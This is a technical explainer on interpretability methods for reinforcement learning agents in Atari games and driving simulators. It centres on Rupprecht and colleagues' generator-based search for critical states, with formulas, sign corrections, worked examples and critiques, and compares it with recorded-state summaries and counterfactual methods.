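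Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of guided backpropagation as a saliency method is in doubt. They argue that it is good enough here because they use it only to weight parts of the frame when training the generator, not to explain the agent. But the weights still affect the generated frames. If an agent ignores an object that matters in the game, training puts little weight on drawing that object well. An object may therefore be missing from the generated frames because the agent ignores it, because the recording rarely contained it, or because it was too small to survive the compression.

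The second term, L_a, compares the agent's outputs on the two frames:

L_a = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²

A(s) is the list of the agent's outputs, such as its Q-values. If the Q-values are 1, 2 and 5 on the real frame and 1, 2 and 4 on the rebuilt one, this loss term is 1. It penalizes a rebuilt frame that looks right to a person but changes the agent's outputs.

The third term keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard Gaussian. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and for a VAE it has a simple form:

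L_KL = ½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum runs over the 100 latent dimensions. A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation adds 2. The encoder therefore learns to place frames near the centre of the latent space unless moving them away lowers the other loss terms enough to compensate. After training, a random draw from a standard Gaussian should decode to a plausible frame, so it is a sensible starting point for the search.

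### Settings for rebuilding it

Rupprecht and colleagues used the same settings for every game.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Training data | 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with a random action 10 percent of the time |
| Encoder | Four convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and stride 2, with 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters, each followed by batch normalization and rectified units |
| Latent space | 100 dimensions; a fully connected layer produces the means and the logarithms of the variances |
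| Decoder | The encoder in reverse, doubling the resolution at each step |
| Output | A 128 × 128 colour image, cropped to the central 84 × 84 pixels |
| Loss weights | η = 0.001 for the agent's outputs, λ = 0.0001 for the KL term |
| Training | Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.001, batches of 16, 2,000 passes through the data |
| Time | About four hours on a Titan Xp graphics card |

The generator produces colour frames because they are easier for people to read, but the agent takes grayscale input. A weighted sum of the colour channels converts the frames to grayscale, and because this sum is differentiable, gradients from the agent's outputs can still guide the generator. The preprint does not specify how the generator makes the four frames of an Atari observation. The simplest reading is that it produces all four at once as 12 colour channels, since the generated state for a driving agent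 consists of eight frames together.

If consecutive frames are one decision apart, ten thousand frames cover about 11 minutes of play. In a game with many levels, the agent may never get past the early ones in that time. The random actions add some situations the agent would not have reached by its own choices. Capturing states from late in the game would require a longer recording, or one that starts from saved emulator states.

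Two thousand passes through so few frames could also lead the generator to memorize them. To check this, apparently on the driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated sample with its closest training frame and counted a pixel as different if any channel differed by more than 25 percent. In 73 percent of the samples, more than a fifth of the pixels were different. For Seaquest, they showed a generated frame beside the training frame with the closest value of the target function. The submarine was in a similar situation in both, but the enemies were in different places. The generator therefore doesn't simply return stored frames. But the pixel count can't show that the new frames make sense as game situations, because blur and drawing errors also make pixels differ.

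### Letting the agent play on rebuilt frames

A good-looking frame may still lack something the agent needs. To test for this, Rupprecht and colleagues passed every frame through the generator during play, so the agent chose its actions from rebuilt frames alone. If the generator preserves everything the agent uses, the score should stay the same. They tested three games and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

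| Frames the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Rebuilt by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Rebuilt with the weighted reconstruction loss only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Rebuilt with the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the agent wins comfortably on real frames but loses on frames from a plain VAE, which Rupprecht and colleagues attribute to the VAE ignoring the ball. Weighting the pixels recovers 12 points, and adding the loss on the agent's outputs recovers another 10, which restores the original agent's score. They did not test the output loss without the weighting, so we don't know whether the weighting is still necessary with the output loss.

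The Atlantis result is also good, though the plain VAE already kept most of the score there. Its score of 109 is above the original agent's 108, which the paper describes as an upper bound, so differences of a point or so are probably noise, though the table has no error ranges. The figures for Atlantis and Q*bert probably count scoring events rather than points, because Q*bert pays 25 points for a single cube and an average of 64 points would mean hardly any play.

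Q*bert shows the limits of the generator. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes. Even with the full method, the agent keeps only about 48 percent of its score, and the improvement from 26 to 31 may not be reliable with 20 runs. The generator loses some detail that the agent relies on, perhaps because the cubes can have so many colour combinations that a short recording contains few of them.

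In a game like this, an extreme generated state is hard to interpret. The agent's predicted value may be very low because the situation is bad, or because the generator has drawn it wrongly and the agent network has never received anything like it. A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by searching the recording for real frames with a similar value and checking whether they show the same kind of situation. It also makes sense to run the rebuilt-frame test for every game before interpreting its images. Rupprecht and colleagues present images from dozens of games, but the scores measure the generator's quality for only three of them.

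A perfect score on the test would still leave two problems. The test uses only latent points that the encoder assigns to frames from play, but the search moves to unusual points. The generator could also be accurate for ordinary frames and poor for the rare ones the search is meant to find.

The other problem is that the loss on the agent's outputs rewards any change to the picture that gives the right Q-values, including a faint pattern that a person would not notice. In Pong, the decoder could in principle leave the ball out and add such a pattern, and the agent would still play well. One way to test for this is to have a second, separately trained agent play on the same rebuilt frames. It would recognize a properly drawn ball but would be less likely to respond to a pattern tuned to the first agent.

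### Searching the latent space

Once the generator is trained, its weights and the agent's weights stay fixed. The search changes only μ and σ, and it lowers a quantity called the energy:

E(μ, σ) = T(A(g(μ + σ · z))) + α · R(μ, σ)

T is the target function, which the researcher chooses. R is the same KL formula as in training, so it is smallest for a standard Gaussian, and α sets its strength. The procedure is as follows:

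1. Start from random values of μ and σ close to the standard Gaussian.
2. Draw z, compute the point μ + σ · z and let the decoder turn it into an observation.
3. Convert the colours to grayscale and run the agent network on the result.
4. Compute T from the agent's outputs and add α · R.
5. Use backpropagation through the agent network and the decoder to find how E changes with each mean and standard deviation.
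6. Move all 200 numbers a small step in the direction that lowers E, and repeat from step 2.

Each search produces one state, and a new random start may give a different one. As in activation maximization, the search finds a local optimum, so the state is more extreme than its neighbours but may not be the most extreme the generator could produce.

The regularizer pulls each mean back towards zero with a force of α times its distance. The search settles where this pull balances the gain in the target function, so a mean moves far from zero only if that changes the agent's outputs a great deal. Without the regularizer, the search would tend to exploit the generator's mistakes. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in planning, where a program searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The search concentrates on sequences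 whose predicted cost is too low because of the model's errors, and these can lie far from the training data. In the Atari case, the search might find a smeared screen to which the agent happens to assign a very low value.

Searching for a distribution, with both μ and σ, avoids a problem with searching for a single point. A random draw from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions almost always lies about 10 units from the centre, so the centre itself is an unusual point and may decode to a blurry average of many frames. A penalty on the length of a single vector would pull the search towards the centre. The KL term avoids this because it is lowest when the distribution is a standard Gaussian, whose draws almost always lie about 10 units out.

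The preprint doesn't give α or the number of steps, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose them. One reasonable approach is to encode the recorded frames, find the usual range of R, and increase α until the search results have R values in that range. If α is too large, every search will return an ordinary frame regardless of the target function.

### The target functions and their signs

Three of the target functions for a Q-network use a smooth version of the highest or lowest Q-value. For Q-values q₁ to q_m, one for each action, the soft maximum is

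M(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ · e^(βqᵢ) / Σₖ e^(βqₖ)

This is an average of the Q-values that gives higher ones more weight, and the sharpness β controls how much more. When β is near zero, M is close to the plain average, and when β is very large, it is close to the highest Q-value. The soft minimum is m(q) = −M(−q). With an exact maximum, each step would affect only the action that currently has the highest value, and the search could jump back and forth between actions.

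Rupprecht and colleagues minimize the energy in their preprint, but the formulas for some of the targets only make sense if maximized. The table gives each formula as printed, what they use it to find, and the version to put into the energy, with the sign changed where needed.

| Target | Formula as printed | States it should find | Term to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| T⁻ | M(q) | Even the best action has a low value | M(q) |
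| T⁺ | m(q) | Even the worst action has a high value | −m(q) |
| T± | M(q) − m(q) | One action is much better than another | m(q) − M(q) |
| Action a | −q_a | Action a has a high value | −q_a |
| S⁺ | Σ q | The average action has a high value | −Σ q |
| S⁻ | −Σ q | The average action has a low value | Σ q |

T⁻ and the single-action target work as printed, while the other four need their signs reversed. Minimizing T± as printed would find states in which all actions have nearly the same value, the opposite of critical states. Minimizing S⁺ and S⁻ as printed would swap the good and bad situations, which is easy to overlook in an unfamiliar game. The preprint also names a seventh target, S±, but gives no formula for it and shows no images made with it.

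The formulas here come from the 2019 preprint. Rupprecht and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2020 with the same title and abstract, so its aims and main claims did not change. With either version, the safest check is to print the agent's Q-values before and after a search and see whether they moved in the intended direction.

T⁺ and S⁺ can rank states differently. Suppose the three actions have values 1, 2 and 5 in one state and 2.5 each in another. S⁺ ranks the first state higher because its values sum to 8 rather than 7.5. T⁺ ranks the second higher because its worst action has a value of 2.5 rather than 1. T⁺ suits a search for safe situations, where no action is very bad, while S⁺ measures how well a player would do by choosing one action at random.

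T± measures how much the choice of action matters, but not how hard the choice is. It is about as large when one action out of 18 is fatal and the rest are equally good as when one action is good and the other 17 are fatal. The second situation is much more dangerous, and telling the two apart requires the full list of Q-values.

### A worked example

Take an agent with three actions whose Q-values are 1, 2 and 5, and set β to 1. The three exponentials are e¹ = 2.72, e² = 7.39 and e⁵ = 148.41, so the soft maximum is

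M = (1 × 2.72 + 2 × 7.39 + 5 × 148.41) / (2.72 + 7.39 + 148.41) = 4.79

For the soft minimum, the exponentials use the negative values, e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007:

m = (1 × 0.368 + 2 × 0.135 + 5 × 0.007) / (0.368 + 0.135 + 0.007) = 1.32

The gap is 4.79 − 1.32 = 3.47, compared with an exact gap of 4. With β = 3, the soft maximum is 5.00, the soft minimum 1.05 and the gap 3.95.

A search for a bad state lowers M, whose gradient is 1.13 with respect to the highest of the three Q-values, −0.08 for the middle one and −0.05 for the lowest. The search therefore pushes the highest Q-value down and the other two very slightly up, because M falls when the weaker actions gain weight in the average. This upward push is small here. Lowering (1/β) · ln Σ e^(βq) instead avoids it, because the gradient of this other smooth maximum is never negative.

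The right β depends on the size of the differences between the Q-values, and the preprint doesn't give the value it uses. Many Atari decisions make little difference, since the agent can correct a move a fraction of a second later. If the Q-values are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, then β = 1 gives a gap of only 0.013 instead of the true 0.2, because the soft maximum and the soft minimum are both close to the average. With β = 50, the gap is 0.199. A search for critical states with a small β would still move in a useful direction, but the regularizer could easily outweigh such a weak target.

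### What the generated states look like

With T⁺, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states that were generally good for the player whatever the next action. With T⁻, they generated losing positions, such as a Seaquest submarine shortly before the end of the game, and, in another game, a screen with nothing left to score. Both kinds of state count as bad because, with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's Q-value is low whenever points are more than a few seconds away.

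The T± states are easier to connect with particular decisions. In Name This Game, a diver guards treasure under water and gets air from a pipe that a boat lowers now and then. The search found states in which the diver was close to the pipe, where taking the air or missing it makes a large difference. In Kung Fu Master, it found states in which the fighter had enemies on both sides and little health left, so the order in which he attacks them is critical. When the search instead raised the value of a single action, moving left, one generated state showed an enemy that the player could avoid with that move.

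The people who wrote these descriptions knew which target had produced each image, so a blind test would be more convincing here too. One could mix states made with T⁺ and T⁻ for the same game and ask someone who knows the game to sort them. The published images don't allow this for most games. The preprint's supplement shows four randomly chosen samples per target for 44 games, but Breakout is the only game shown there with more than one target.

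The supplement fairly represents typical output because its samples are random and its settings are fixed. Rupprecht and colleagues did not tune the method for each game, although they did choose a meaningful target for each and avoided buttons the game doesn't use. They note that other settings would work better for some games and that longer training would give sharper images for visually complex games.

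They also got reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, although their DQN agent had not learned a meaningful policy for that game. They present this as a strength of the method, and it is a strength of the generator. But it also means that a plausible image is not evidence that the agent knows anything about the game. The generator learned from the recorded frames what a room in Montezuma's Revenge looks like, and the search then picked a room using Q-values that mean very little. For agents that play badly, it therefore makes sense to check whether the Q-values predict the actual returns before interpreting a state with an extreme value.

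#### The second algorithm

Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether the method depends on Q-learning by applying it to a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR. This 2017 algorithm learns a policy and a state value, as A2C does, but adjusts each weight update using an estimate of how much the update will change the policy. They took the agent from a public code collection and trained a new generator for it with the same settings as before.

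The T± search returned images of submarines low on oxygen or close to enemies. Rupprecht and colleagues interpret these as states that could end well or badly, because a submarine low on oxygen may surface or suffocate, and one close to enemies may score or die. They found the images almost identical in quality to those for the DQN agent, which is good evidence that the generator and the search work with another kind of agent.

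The interpretation of the states is less certain. ACKTR has only one state-value output, and a single number has no gap between highest and lowest, so T± must have used the action outputs. As with A2C, these outputs reflect the policy's preferences among actions, not expected returns. The low-oxygen images fit an interpretation in terms of outcomes, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. To find a state with an extreme expected return, one can search for inputs that raise or lower ACKTR's state-value output.

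### Diffusion models and other newer generators

Since 2019, diffusion models have become the leading way to generate realistic images. During training, a network learns to remove noise added to real images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, trained such a model, DIAMOND, to produce the next frame of an Atari game from the preceding frames and actions. They used it to train new agents inside the generated game, not to search for extreme states of an existing agent.

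DIAMOND's developers argue that compressing a frame into a compact code can remove small details that matter to an agent, as the plain VAE did with the ball in Pong. They chose diffusion because it avoids this by working directly on the pixels, and the same reason applies to the search. With play limited to about two hours per game, agents trained in DIAMOND scored 132.5 in Breakout, compared with 83.7 for the best agent trained inside any of the five competing models. In Bank Heist, however, the DIAMOND agent scored 19.7 and the best competitor scored 649.0. These scores depend on much more than the quality of the frames, so they are only indirect evidence about the generator.

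DIAMOND also takes more compute. One run took about 2.9 days on an Nvidia RTX 4090, including the time spent training the agent, while the VAE trained for four hours on a Titan Xp, a much slower card.

A diffusion model on pixels has no short latent vector to search, but one can steer its denoising by shifting the image a little at each step in a direction that changes the agent's outputs. The closest work to this search that uses steering is an attack on trained agents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent's own Q-function to steer a diffusion model toward realistic frames that mislead the agent. They did this in Atari games including Pong and Freeway, in Doom and in a driving simulator.

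Their aim differs from that of Rupprecht and colleagues, because a frame that leads an agent to a bad choice need not show an extreme situation. But two of their improvements would also help the search for extreme states. Their model generates each frame to fit the frames before it, whereas the VAE generates an observation with no past. They also made the frames more realistic by adding a separate autoencoder, trained only on real frames, that measures how unusual a generated frame is. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off that α controls in the VAE search, with frames becoming less realistic as the agent's outputs steered the generator more strongly.

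Uses of this kind are still rare. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of diffusion models into six roles: planning, learning a policy, imitating an expert, exploring, simulating the environment and modelling rewards. All six help to build an agent, and none involves examining a trained one.

Researchers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft have trained models to generate disturbances, such as errors in the sensor readings, rather than the observations themselves. A simulator then determines whether the system fails. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that as many as 21 percent of the sensor errors its model generated led to a collision, and that its samples covered about 80 percent of the known range of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical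 Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports failure rates above 66 percent even on difficult problems such as landing a spacecraft, where failures are otherwise rare. Training took hours, longer than for simpler methods.

These methods improve on the latent search in two ways. The simulator confirms every failure, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own Q-values or judge a picture by eye. The methods also aim to sample all the ways a system can fail, in proportion to their likelihood, whereas the latent search returns one local optimum per start, and many starts may lead to the same situation. These methods should be fairly easy to apply to Atari, because the emulator is a fast and exact simulator. They would not entirely replace the generated frames, because they find only states in which the agent fails, and states in which it wrongly expects to fail are also worth knowing about.

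Better image quality doesn't make a generator reliable for studying failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared what policies do in generated sequences with what they do in reference runs. Models that closely matched the reference success rate could still be wrong about which failures occurred or when, and they often understated how much a change in the scene affected success. The rebuilt-frame test on Pong compares only average scores, so it could also miss differences in how the agent fails. For example, an agent could score 14 on both real and rebuilt frames but miss fast balls on the real ones and balls near the edge on the rebuilt ones. Recording where the ball was each time the agent lost a point, on both kinds of frames, would show whether the generator preserves the agent's weaknesses as well as its score.

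## Checking that a generated state reveals a real weakness

Rupprecht and colleagues inferred three flaws from the generated states of three agents, one that plays Seaquest and two that drive a simulated car, and confirmed two of the flaws by letting the agent act. Confirmation matters because a strange generated state may reflect what the agent has learned, the frames the generator learned from, or an error in the agent's estimates that the search has exploited.

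### Low oxygen in Seaquest

In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states in which a chosen action has a high Q-value, using a different action each time. Many of the states showed a low oxygen meter. That is reasonable when the action is up, but low-oxygen states also appeared for all the other actions. They concluded that the agent had not learned how important surfacing is. They then ran several rollouts and found that the agent died mainly from suffocation rather than collision with enemies.

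The rollouts are good evidence that this agent handles oxygen badly, because they come from the real game. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because the preprint doesn't give the number of rollouts or deaths. The problem is also common in this game. The Atari Zoo's A2C and evolved agents never surface.

The images alone are much weaker evidence. An agent that rarely surfaces spends much of each life with little air, and the generator learned from 10,000 frames of that agent's play, so low-oxygen states might turn up in most searches whatever the target function. Judging this requires knowing how common such states are in the recording, which the preprint doesn't report. Suppose 8 of 16 generated states show low oxygen. If a quarter of the recorded frames also show it, chance would produce 8 or more such states about 3 percent of the time. If 40 percent of the recorded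 frames show it, that figure rises to 28 percent, and we could learn little about the agent from the images.

The images also don't show which action the agent would take. Raising the Q-value of moving left probably raises the other Q-values too, so the agent might still prefer moving up in a state generated to maximize the value of moving left. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report the full list of Q-values, which would show whether this happens.

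Even accurate Q-values could be high shortly before suffocation. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 14 decisions away counts for about half its size, and one 75 decisions away for about 2 percent. If each decision lasts four frames, 75 decisions take five seconds. A submarine with five seconds of air and plenty of fish in front of it therefore has almost the same discounted return as one with a full tank. The agent may read the oxygen meter correctly and still suffocate, because its training objective gives it little reason to surface. Longer training with the same discount factor would not fix this. Surfacing also doesn't always help, because in Seaquest a submarine that surfaces without a rescued diver on board loses a life.

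### Braking on an empty road

The first driving agent learned with A2C to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians crossing the road. Its observation covers eight moments, each with a grayscale picture, a depth map and a semantic segmentation, which colours every pixel by the type of object it shows. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states that favour braking and published three random samples. Cars and people appeared prominently, as they should, but one of the three showed an empty road. The researchers interpret this as a flaw, unnecessary braking, which they mention is a well-known problem in automated driving.

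The paper does not report a drive in which the agent actually braked on an empty road, so the only evidence for the finding is one picture. It shows the segmentation for only the first of the eight moments, and a pedestrian could be present in one of the other seven. One sample in three is also weak evidence of frequency, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

The agent also might not brake in the generated state. The search raises the output for braking as far as the regularizer allows, but A2C chooses actions by comparing outputs, so another action could still be more probable. This is easy to check in a simulator by comparing how often the agent brakes on empty roads and on roads with pedestrians.

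### Pedestrians missing from the low-value states

The second driving agent received segmentation images from four moments, each 128 by 128 pixels. It trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed either at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Rupprecht and colleagues chose this setting to resemble data from real roads, where people rarely run in front of cars. They generated 16 states with T⁻, the target for a low expected return. The samples included traffic lights, other cars and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned that hitting pedestrians is bad. When they moved it to a simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran over pedestrians.

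This argument relies on a kind of state being absent, but the generator alone could cause that. If it was trained on the agent's own play, as the method prescribes, its training data contained few or no frames of a person stepping in front of the car. A search would then return no near-collisions, even for an agent that gives them a very low value. The generator may also draw pedestrians badly because the agent ignores them, in which case their absence would partly reflect the agent.

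The sample is also small. If one search in six ended in a near-collision, 16 searches would still return none about 5 percent of the time. Each search looks for a very low value, so the searches could also miss collisions if the agent assigns collisions a low value but some other situation a lower one.

The test with careless pedestrians confirms that the agent is dangerous, but this was predictable from the training environment, because an agent that has never hit anyone has had no chance to learn to avoid it. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report a collision rate or compare the agent with one trained among careless pedestrians. Such a comparison would show how many of the collisions were avoidable, since no driver can stop for someone who steps out directly in front of the car. It would also test the argument from missing samples. If T⁻ produced near-collisions for the agent trained among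 careless pedestrians, using a generator that can draw them, their absence for the other agent would be much stronger evidence.

### Extreme values that are estimation errors

A search for extreme values tends to find states where the agent's estimate is most wrong. Suppose 1,000 states all have a true value of 2, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The state with the highest estimate will be rated about 3.6, although it is no better than the others. Generated frames will probably make the problem worse, because training corrected the agent's estimates only on frames it saw.

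Errors of this kind have already caused trouble on Atari. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man and wanted to rank recorded states by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. This had worked in a simpler version of the game with four actions, but not in the Atari version, which has nine. Some of the nine actions overlap, since left and up-left often have the same effect in a maze, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent learns little about the value of an action it neglects, so the Q-value for that action may be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

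The same problem affects two of the target functions used with the generator, T± and T⁺, because both depend on the lowest Q-value. T⁺ searches for states where even the worst action is good. T⁻ depends mainly on the highest Q-value, which belongs to the action the agent would normally take, so experience has corrected that value more often.

Researchers can compare the agent's estimate with the return it went on to collect only for recorded frames, because no gameplay follows a generated frame. The closest substitute is to find recorded frames that show the same situation and check whether the agent's estimates are accurate there.

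### Does a different picture show a new situation?

Rupprecht and colleagues present their pixel comparison as evidence that the generator can produce situations missing from the recording. The full results below show how much the samples differ from their closest training frames, using the same 25 percent threshold for each pixel.

| Pixels that differ from the closest training frame | Share of generated samples |
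|---|---|
| More than 10 percent | 99 percent |
| More than 20 percent | 73 percent |
| More than 30 percent | 16 percent |
| More than 40 percent | 4 percent |
| More than 50 percent | 1 percent |
| More than 60 percent | 1 percent |
| More than 70 percent | 0 percent |

On average a quarter of the pixels differed, which Rupprecht and colleagues consider high because the frames share a layout of road, buildings and sky. The samples seem to have come from the driving simulator, since the layout includes a road. If so, the only evidence for Atari is one Seaquest frame.

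Many pixels can differ even when the agent's situation isn't new. When a car turns slightly, the edges of all the buildings move, which changes many pixels, but the agent faces the same problem. Fifty-seven percent of the samples differ in 20 to 30 percent of their pixels, and a generator that redrew its training frames with a constant amount of blur could produce similar clustering. If the 25 percent threshold for counting a pixel as different is relative to its original value, even faint noise in dark areas would count.

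The opposite error is likely in Atari games. If the submarine covers 100 of a frame's 7,056 pixels, moving it from the seabed to the surface changes at most 200 pixels, less than 3 percent. By this measure the new frame is nearly a copy, although the agent should act quite differently in it. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving images by pixel distance is not very meaningful because the background dominates, but the figures in the table still depend on pixel distance.

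The test also lacks a baseline, which could come from recording another 10,000 frames from the same agent and comparing them with the training frames in the same way. If about 73 percent of these new frames also differed in more than a fifth of their pixels, the generator would be no better than a longer recording at producing new situations. Comparing the contents of the frames would be more meaningful. In Seaquest, a generated state would count as new if no recorded frame had a similar combination of features such as the oxygen level, the submarine's depth and the positions of nearby enemies.

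### Picking critical states from recorded play

The simplest alternative to a generator is to record the agent's play, compute a score for every state and look at the states with the highest scores. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed two such scores for deciding whether a state s is critical. One uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

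H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s), and s is critical if H(s) < t

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a, and t is a threshold that the researcher sets. With four equally likely actions the entropy is 1.39, and with 97 percent on one action and 1 percent on each of the others it is about 0.17. The other score compares the best action with a random one:

s is critical if max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

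Huang and colleagues found the Q-value version more reliable. They trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can without losing much return, so low entropy suggests that the choice of action matters. Ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which would make every state look critical. The entropy score therefore suits few of the Zoo's agents.

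*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) instead ranked states by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which T± measures. The three Q-value scores differ most when there are many actions. In the invented example below, a game has 18 actions, each worth either 0 or 5.

| Score | One action is fatal, 17 are safe | One action is safe, 17 are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 5 | 5 |
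| Highest minus mean | 0.28 | 4.72 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 0 | 5 |

The other two scores separate the two states that T± treats alike, and either could replace it as the target function for a generator.

#### What the user studies found

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent and keeps the five highest-scoring states, each with a clip of 40 consecutive steps. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids states that resemble ones already in the summary. Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and asked people to pick the better of two agents from their clips. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV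 were about five times as high as with random clips. Participants' confidence often did not match their accuracy.

Huber and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with their modified score, on three DQN agents they had trained on the Atari version. In a study with 133 participants, people again did better with the summaries than with randomly chosen clips, both at picking the better agent and at identifying which objects mattered to each agent's strategy. Adding saliency maps to the clips did not significantly improve the results.

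Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing critical states helps people distinguish a weaker policy from a better one. They trained two policies on a driving task, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. The two had similar crash rates, with one crash per 700 steps for the better policy and one per 640 for the worse. From 10,000 recorded steps, they grouped the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical state in each. Other participants saw a one-minute rollout or random states. Of the 60 participants, only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported less trust in the worse policy, but that difference was not significant.

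In an earlier experiment, 72 people judged Pong policies. Some saw a set of critical states that lacked an important one, such as the ball approaching from above. They did not rate the policy significantly lower than participants who saw a correct set, though they were slightly more inclined to take control from it (p = 0.11). Participants responded much more strongly when they saw the policy take a wrong action. Someone looking through 16 generated driving scenes is therefore more likely to notice a strange scene than the absence of a dangerous one, such as a scene with pedestrians.

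#### Recorded states against generated states

None of these studies included generated states, and Rupprecht and colleagues ran no user study, so there is no direct evidence that generated states help people more than recorded ones. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for its user study. Recorded states also have practical advantages. They are real, they come with the moments before and after, and finding them takes no extra training.

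Scores based on Q-value gaps have the same weakness as generated states, because both depend on the agent's own judgment. Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may not recognize the states that people consider important. If a Seaquest agent's Q-values do not depend on the oxygen meter, the gap between actions will not grow as the air runs out, and neither HIGHLIGHTS nor a T± search will favour those moments. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the states with the largest gaps represent the agent's best performance, so the paper's summaries also use other criteria to show an agent's limitations.

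A generator should help find states that never occurred in recorded play. In the pedestrian case, however, neither the recordings nor the search produced near-collisions. Collisions appeared only after Rupprecht and colleagues changed how the simulated pedestrians behaved.

### Checks in order of cost

A researcher who suspects a flaw from generated states can test it in four steps, starting with those that need no new training.

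1. Run rollouts. Write down the predicted failure first, for example that more than half of the submarine's deaths will be by suffocation. Then let the agent play at least 100 lives, with sticky actions, and count the causes of death. If no life out of 100 ends in suffocation, the true rate is probably below 3 percent.

2. Apply the same target function to the recorded frames. Count how often the suspicious feature, such as low oxygen, appears in four sets: all recorded frames, the recorded frames with the most extreme target values, random draws from the generator, and the search results. If it is as common in the random draws as in the search results, the search has added no evidence about the agent. If it is also common among the extreme recorded frames, the researcher can study it there, with the real continuation of play. If it appears only in the search results, it may be a new situation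 or an artifact of the generator.

3. Train a second generator on a different recording and repeat the search. An artifact of the first generator is unlikely to recur. Two generators that learned from the same kind of play will share its gaps, however, so the second recording should include the situation in question. For the driving agent, this means frames with careless pedestrians. Before searching, check that the generator can rebuild a frame with a person in front of the car. If it can, and the search still returns no near-collisions, their absence is evidence about the agent. At about four hours of training per generator, this is affordable for most studies.

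4. Repeat the whole procedure on an agent with a deliberate flaw. Huber and colleagues made agents with known priorities by changing the reward, so that one agent earned points only for eating power pills and another lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. For Seaquest, one could train an agent with the oxygen meter painted over, and choose as a control an agent that sees the meter and surfaces reliably. A person who doesn't know which agent is which then inspects the generated states for both. If this person reports an oxygen problem for both agents, the method raises false alarms, and if for neither, it misses real flaws. Rollouts should confirm the planted flaw beforehand, because an agent that can't see the meter might still learn to surface at regular intervals. A reward function is no guarantee of behaviour either. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining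 Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a Pac-Man agent with no special weighting of its rewards concentrated on normal pills, which earned the smallest reward of anything it could eat.

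## Finding a small change that flips the agent's action

HIGHLIGHTS and the other Q-value scores pick out states where the choice of action matters, but they don't show which part of the screen determines the agent's choice. A submarine low on air may turn upward because of the oxygen meter, a nearby fish or the waterline. One way to find out is to change the state slightly until the agent acts differently, then look at which part of the screen changed.

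### Counterfactual states and decision boundaries

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced the counterfactual state for this purpose. Suppose an agent chooses action a in state s, and let a′ be another action. The counterfactual state is

s′ = the x that minimizes d(s, x), subject to a′ being the agent's choice in x

Here d measures the distance between states. Olson and colleagues also want s′ to resemble a real game frame, which is the hard part.

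*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders, where the player fires at rows of approaching aliens. In the original frame, the agent moves left and shoots. With one alien removed, it moves right, so the alien apparently affected its choice. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) shows a Ms. Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it doesn't recognize the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

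The agent's decision boundary consists of the states where two actions tie as its top choice, and the search for s′ looks for the nearest point on the other side. A state close to the boundary needs only a small change to flip the action. In many Atari states, two actions are nearly tied because either would work, so a flip there means little. Starting from states where the agent clearly prefers one action is more informative. Olson and colleagues chose their starting states by the entropy of the policy, which Huang and colleagues had used to find critical states.

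### When the flip is only an adversarial perturbation

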